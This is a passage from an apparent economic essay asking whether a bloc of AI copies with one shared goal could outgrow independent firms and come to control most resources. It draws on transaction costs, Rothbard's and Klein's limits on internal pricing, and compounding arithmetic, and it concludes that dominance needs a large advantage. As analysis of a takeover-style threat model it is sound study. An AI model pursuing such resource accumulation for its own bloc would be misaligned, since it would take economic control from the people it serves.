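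Evidence from past technology doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Telephones and computers made it much easier to deal with outside suppliers, yet many firms grew larger because head offices used the same technology to manage more people. Atalay and colleagues found that common ownership increased shipments more in industries that invested heavily in information technology. Before they corrected for firms buying plants they already wanted to trade with, common ownership increased shipments as much as an 81% cut in distance would in those industries, and as much as a 66% cut would in others. They also cite research linking new information technology to production being split among more firms.

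AI will probably reduce the costs of trade between owners most where a buyer can specify a product and check it on delivery, as with flour. It will help less with open-ended work such as research, where nobody can say in advance what a good result is. A contract for such work leaves much to the supplier's judgement, and each change of direction can mean a new negotiation. The buyer may also hesitate to explain the project fully to a company that works for its competitors. Copies with a shared goal can change course without renegotiating and tell each other everything relevant. A bloc's advantage should therefore last longest in open-ended work.

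AI could also create new obstacles to trade between owners. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion, since people may receive more offers than they can consider if making an offer takes no effort. They also expect sellers to make their prices harder to compare, and say the overall effect on people's welfare is an open question. Members of a bloc would have no reason to flood one another with offers or disguise their prices.

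If the costs of trading between owners fell almost to zero, thousands of separate companies could coordinate as closely as the divisions of one firm. The bloc's advantage would then disappear, and the only remaining difference would be whose goals the economy serves.

### The prices a growing bloc would lose

A small bloc can look up the market price of flour and have its mill charge its bakeries that price. If the mill loses money, the bloc should probably buy its flour elsewhere. In 1962 the American economist Murray Rothbard argued that every firm depends on outside prices in this way. *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (Klein 1996) develops his argument, which extends Mises's criticism of socialism to private firms. If a firm is the only producer and the only user of a component, the component has no market price. The firm then can't tell which of its divisions are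 profitable, so it doesn't know where to invest.

A single firm that ran the whole economy would face the same problem as a socialist state, even if it had grown through voluntary mergers. Rothbard concluded that no firm could reach this size in a free market. Mises thought that the planned economies of his time could keep accounts only because they could refer to prices abroad. This version of the argument doesn't involve motives, so a shared goal would not answer it.

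Rothbard's limit is too strict. Klein observes that innovative firms are more likely to use components that nobody else makes, and he treats the lack of a market price for them as an extra cost of innovation, not as something that makes innovation impossible. Such firms often set an internal price by adding a margin to the component's production cost or by letting divisions bargain. Klein's claim that these substitutes carry less information than market prices is more plausible, but he found little empirical work on whether firms that rely on them do worse.

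A bloc's shadow prices would substitute for market prices better than most firms' internal prices do, because they would be based on honest reports. But the central kitchen calculated its shadow prices from its own recipes. If an outside bakery had found a way to bake rolls in half the time, the kitchen could have seen this from the bakery's lower price but not from its own calculation. Internal prices can therefore replace market prices for dividing up resources, but they are a poor test of the bloc's own methods.

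Klein also stresses Mises's point that a market depends on investors, who decide which businesses should exist. Managers told to imitate a market can reproduce its routine buying and selling, but not these decisions. In a bloc, copies with their own budgets could make such decisions, but the bloc would still be at some disadvantage if those copies tended to make the same mistakes.

Rothbard thought that one other seller was enough to provide a useful price. That may be optimistic if the seller depends on the bloc for most of its sales, since its price would then mostly reflect what the bloc was willing to pay. The bloc could keep outside mills in business by buying a twentieth of its flour from them. If their flour cost 10% more than its own, this would raise its total spending on flour by 0.5%. It would have to do the same for thousands of goods, with enough suppliers of each to try different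 methods, but the cost seems modest. The bloc would have to recognise the value of outside prices before it absorbed the last suppliers.

The problem would be most serious for a bloc whose methods were already better than any outsider's. Klein quotes a 1991 account of the Soviet economy, according to which planning worked best when the country was catching up, because the planners could copy what already worked elsewhere. A bloc that was ahead would have nobody to copy, so part of its advantage would shrink as it succeeded.

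### Whether a small advantage compounds

A modest advantage could still matter a great deal if the bloc reinvested it for long enough. Suppose the bloc has 1% of all resources and everyone else reinvests a return of 30% a year. If the bloc gets 10% more out of what it has, its return is 33%, so its resources grow 3 percentage points faster. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99, grows by 3% a year, and reaches 1 to 1 after about 150 years. With a return of 300% a year, the difference is 30 points and the bloc needs about 15 years.

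Both figures rest on several assumptions:

- Owners reinvest each gain as soon as it arrives. If they reinvested once a year, the bloc would need about 200 years at the lower return and 64 at the higher one.
- The advantage raises the net return by a tenth. If instead the bloc used up and replaced all its resources each year and got 10% more from them, its return would be 43% where others earned 30%. It would then reach half in about 48 years.
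- Neither the returns nor the bloc's advantage change as it grows.
- The bloc grows only from its own returns, and everyone saves the same share of them.

For the bloc to keep gaining on its rivals, the saving also has to recur every year, and the bloc has to reinvest it. Suppose the bloc closes its audit department and gains a single sum equal to 10% of its resources. If it invests the money, its share of all resources rises from 1% to about 1.1% and stays there, because it then grows no faster than anyone else. If the owner spends the saving, whether once or every year, the owner lives better but the bloc's share stays at 1%.

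The assumption of constant returns is the biggest problem. If everyone else's resources grow by a factor of G and the bloc's advantage is e (0.1 for 10%), the ratio of the bloc's resources to everyone else's grows by a factor of G^e. To get from 1% of all resources to half, the bloc needs G to equal 99^(1/e). With a 10% advantage, that is about 90 billion billion, whether the return is 30% or 300%. A higher return brings the bloc to half sooner only because the whole economy grows faster.

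| Bloc's advantage in returns | Years at a 30% return | Years at a 300% return | Growth of everyone else by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153 | 15 | 90 billion billion times |
| 25% | 61 | 6 | 96 million times |
| 50% | 31 | 3 | 9,801 times |
| 100% | 15 | 1.5 | 99 times |

An economy would run short of energy and materials long before it had grown 90 billion billion times. If everyone else grew a thousandfold before growth slowed, a bloc whose returns were 10% higher than everyone else's would go from 1% of resources to about 2%, while one whose returns were twice as high would go from 1% to about 91%. Whether unity leads to dominance by this route therefore depends mainly on the size of the advantage, and the figures for existing firms are closer to 10% than to a doubling.

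The advantage may also shrink over time. If AI improved contracts between owners so quickly that a 10% advantage halved every five years, the bloc would never hold more than about 1.24% of all resources at a return of 30%, or about 8% at a return of 300%. The bloc could do better if its advantage grew with its size, as Dai's argument about economies of scale implies, at least until it began to lose useful outside prices.

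Where customers buy whatever is cheapest, a bloc with costs 10% lower could raise money from investors, as well as reinvesting its profits, and take most of the trade within a few years. Its rivals' returns would then fall below 30%, and the gap would widen. Shulman's claim that a modest edge would let groups of emulations outbid everyone else relied on this kind of competition. But the bloc would have to charge less to win these customers, some of whom would be its rivals, so it would pass part of its saving on to them.
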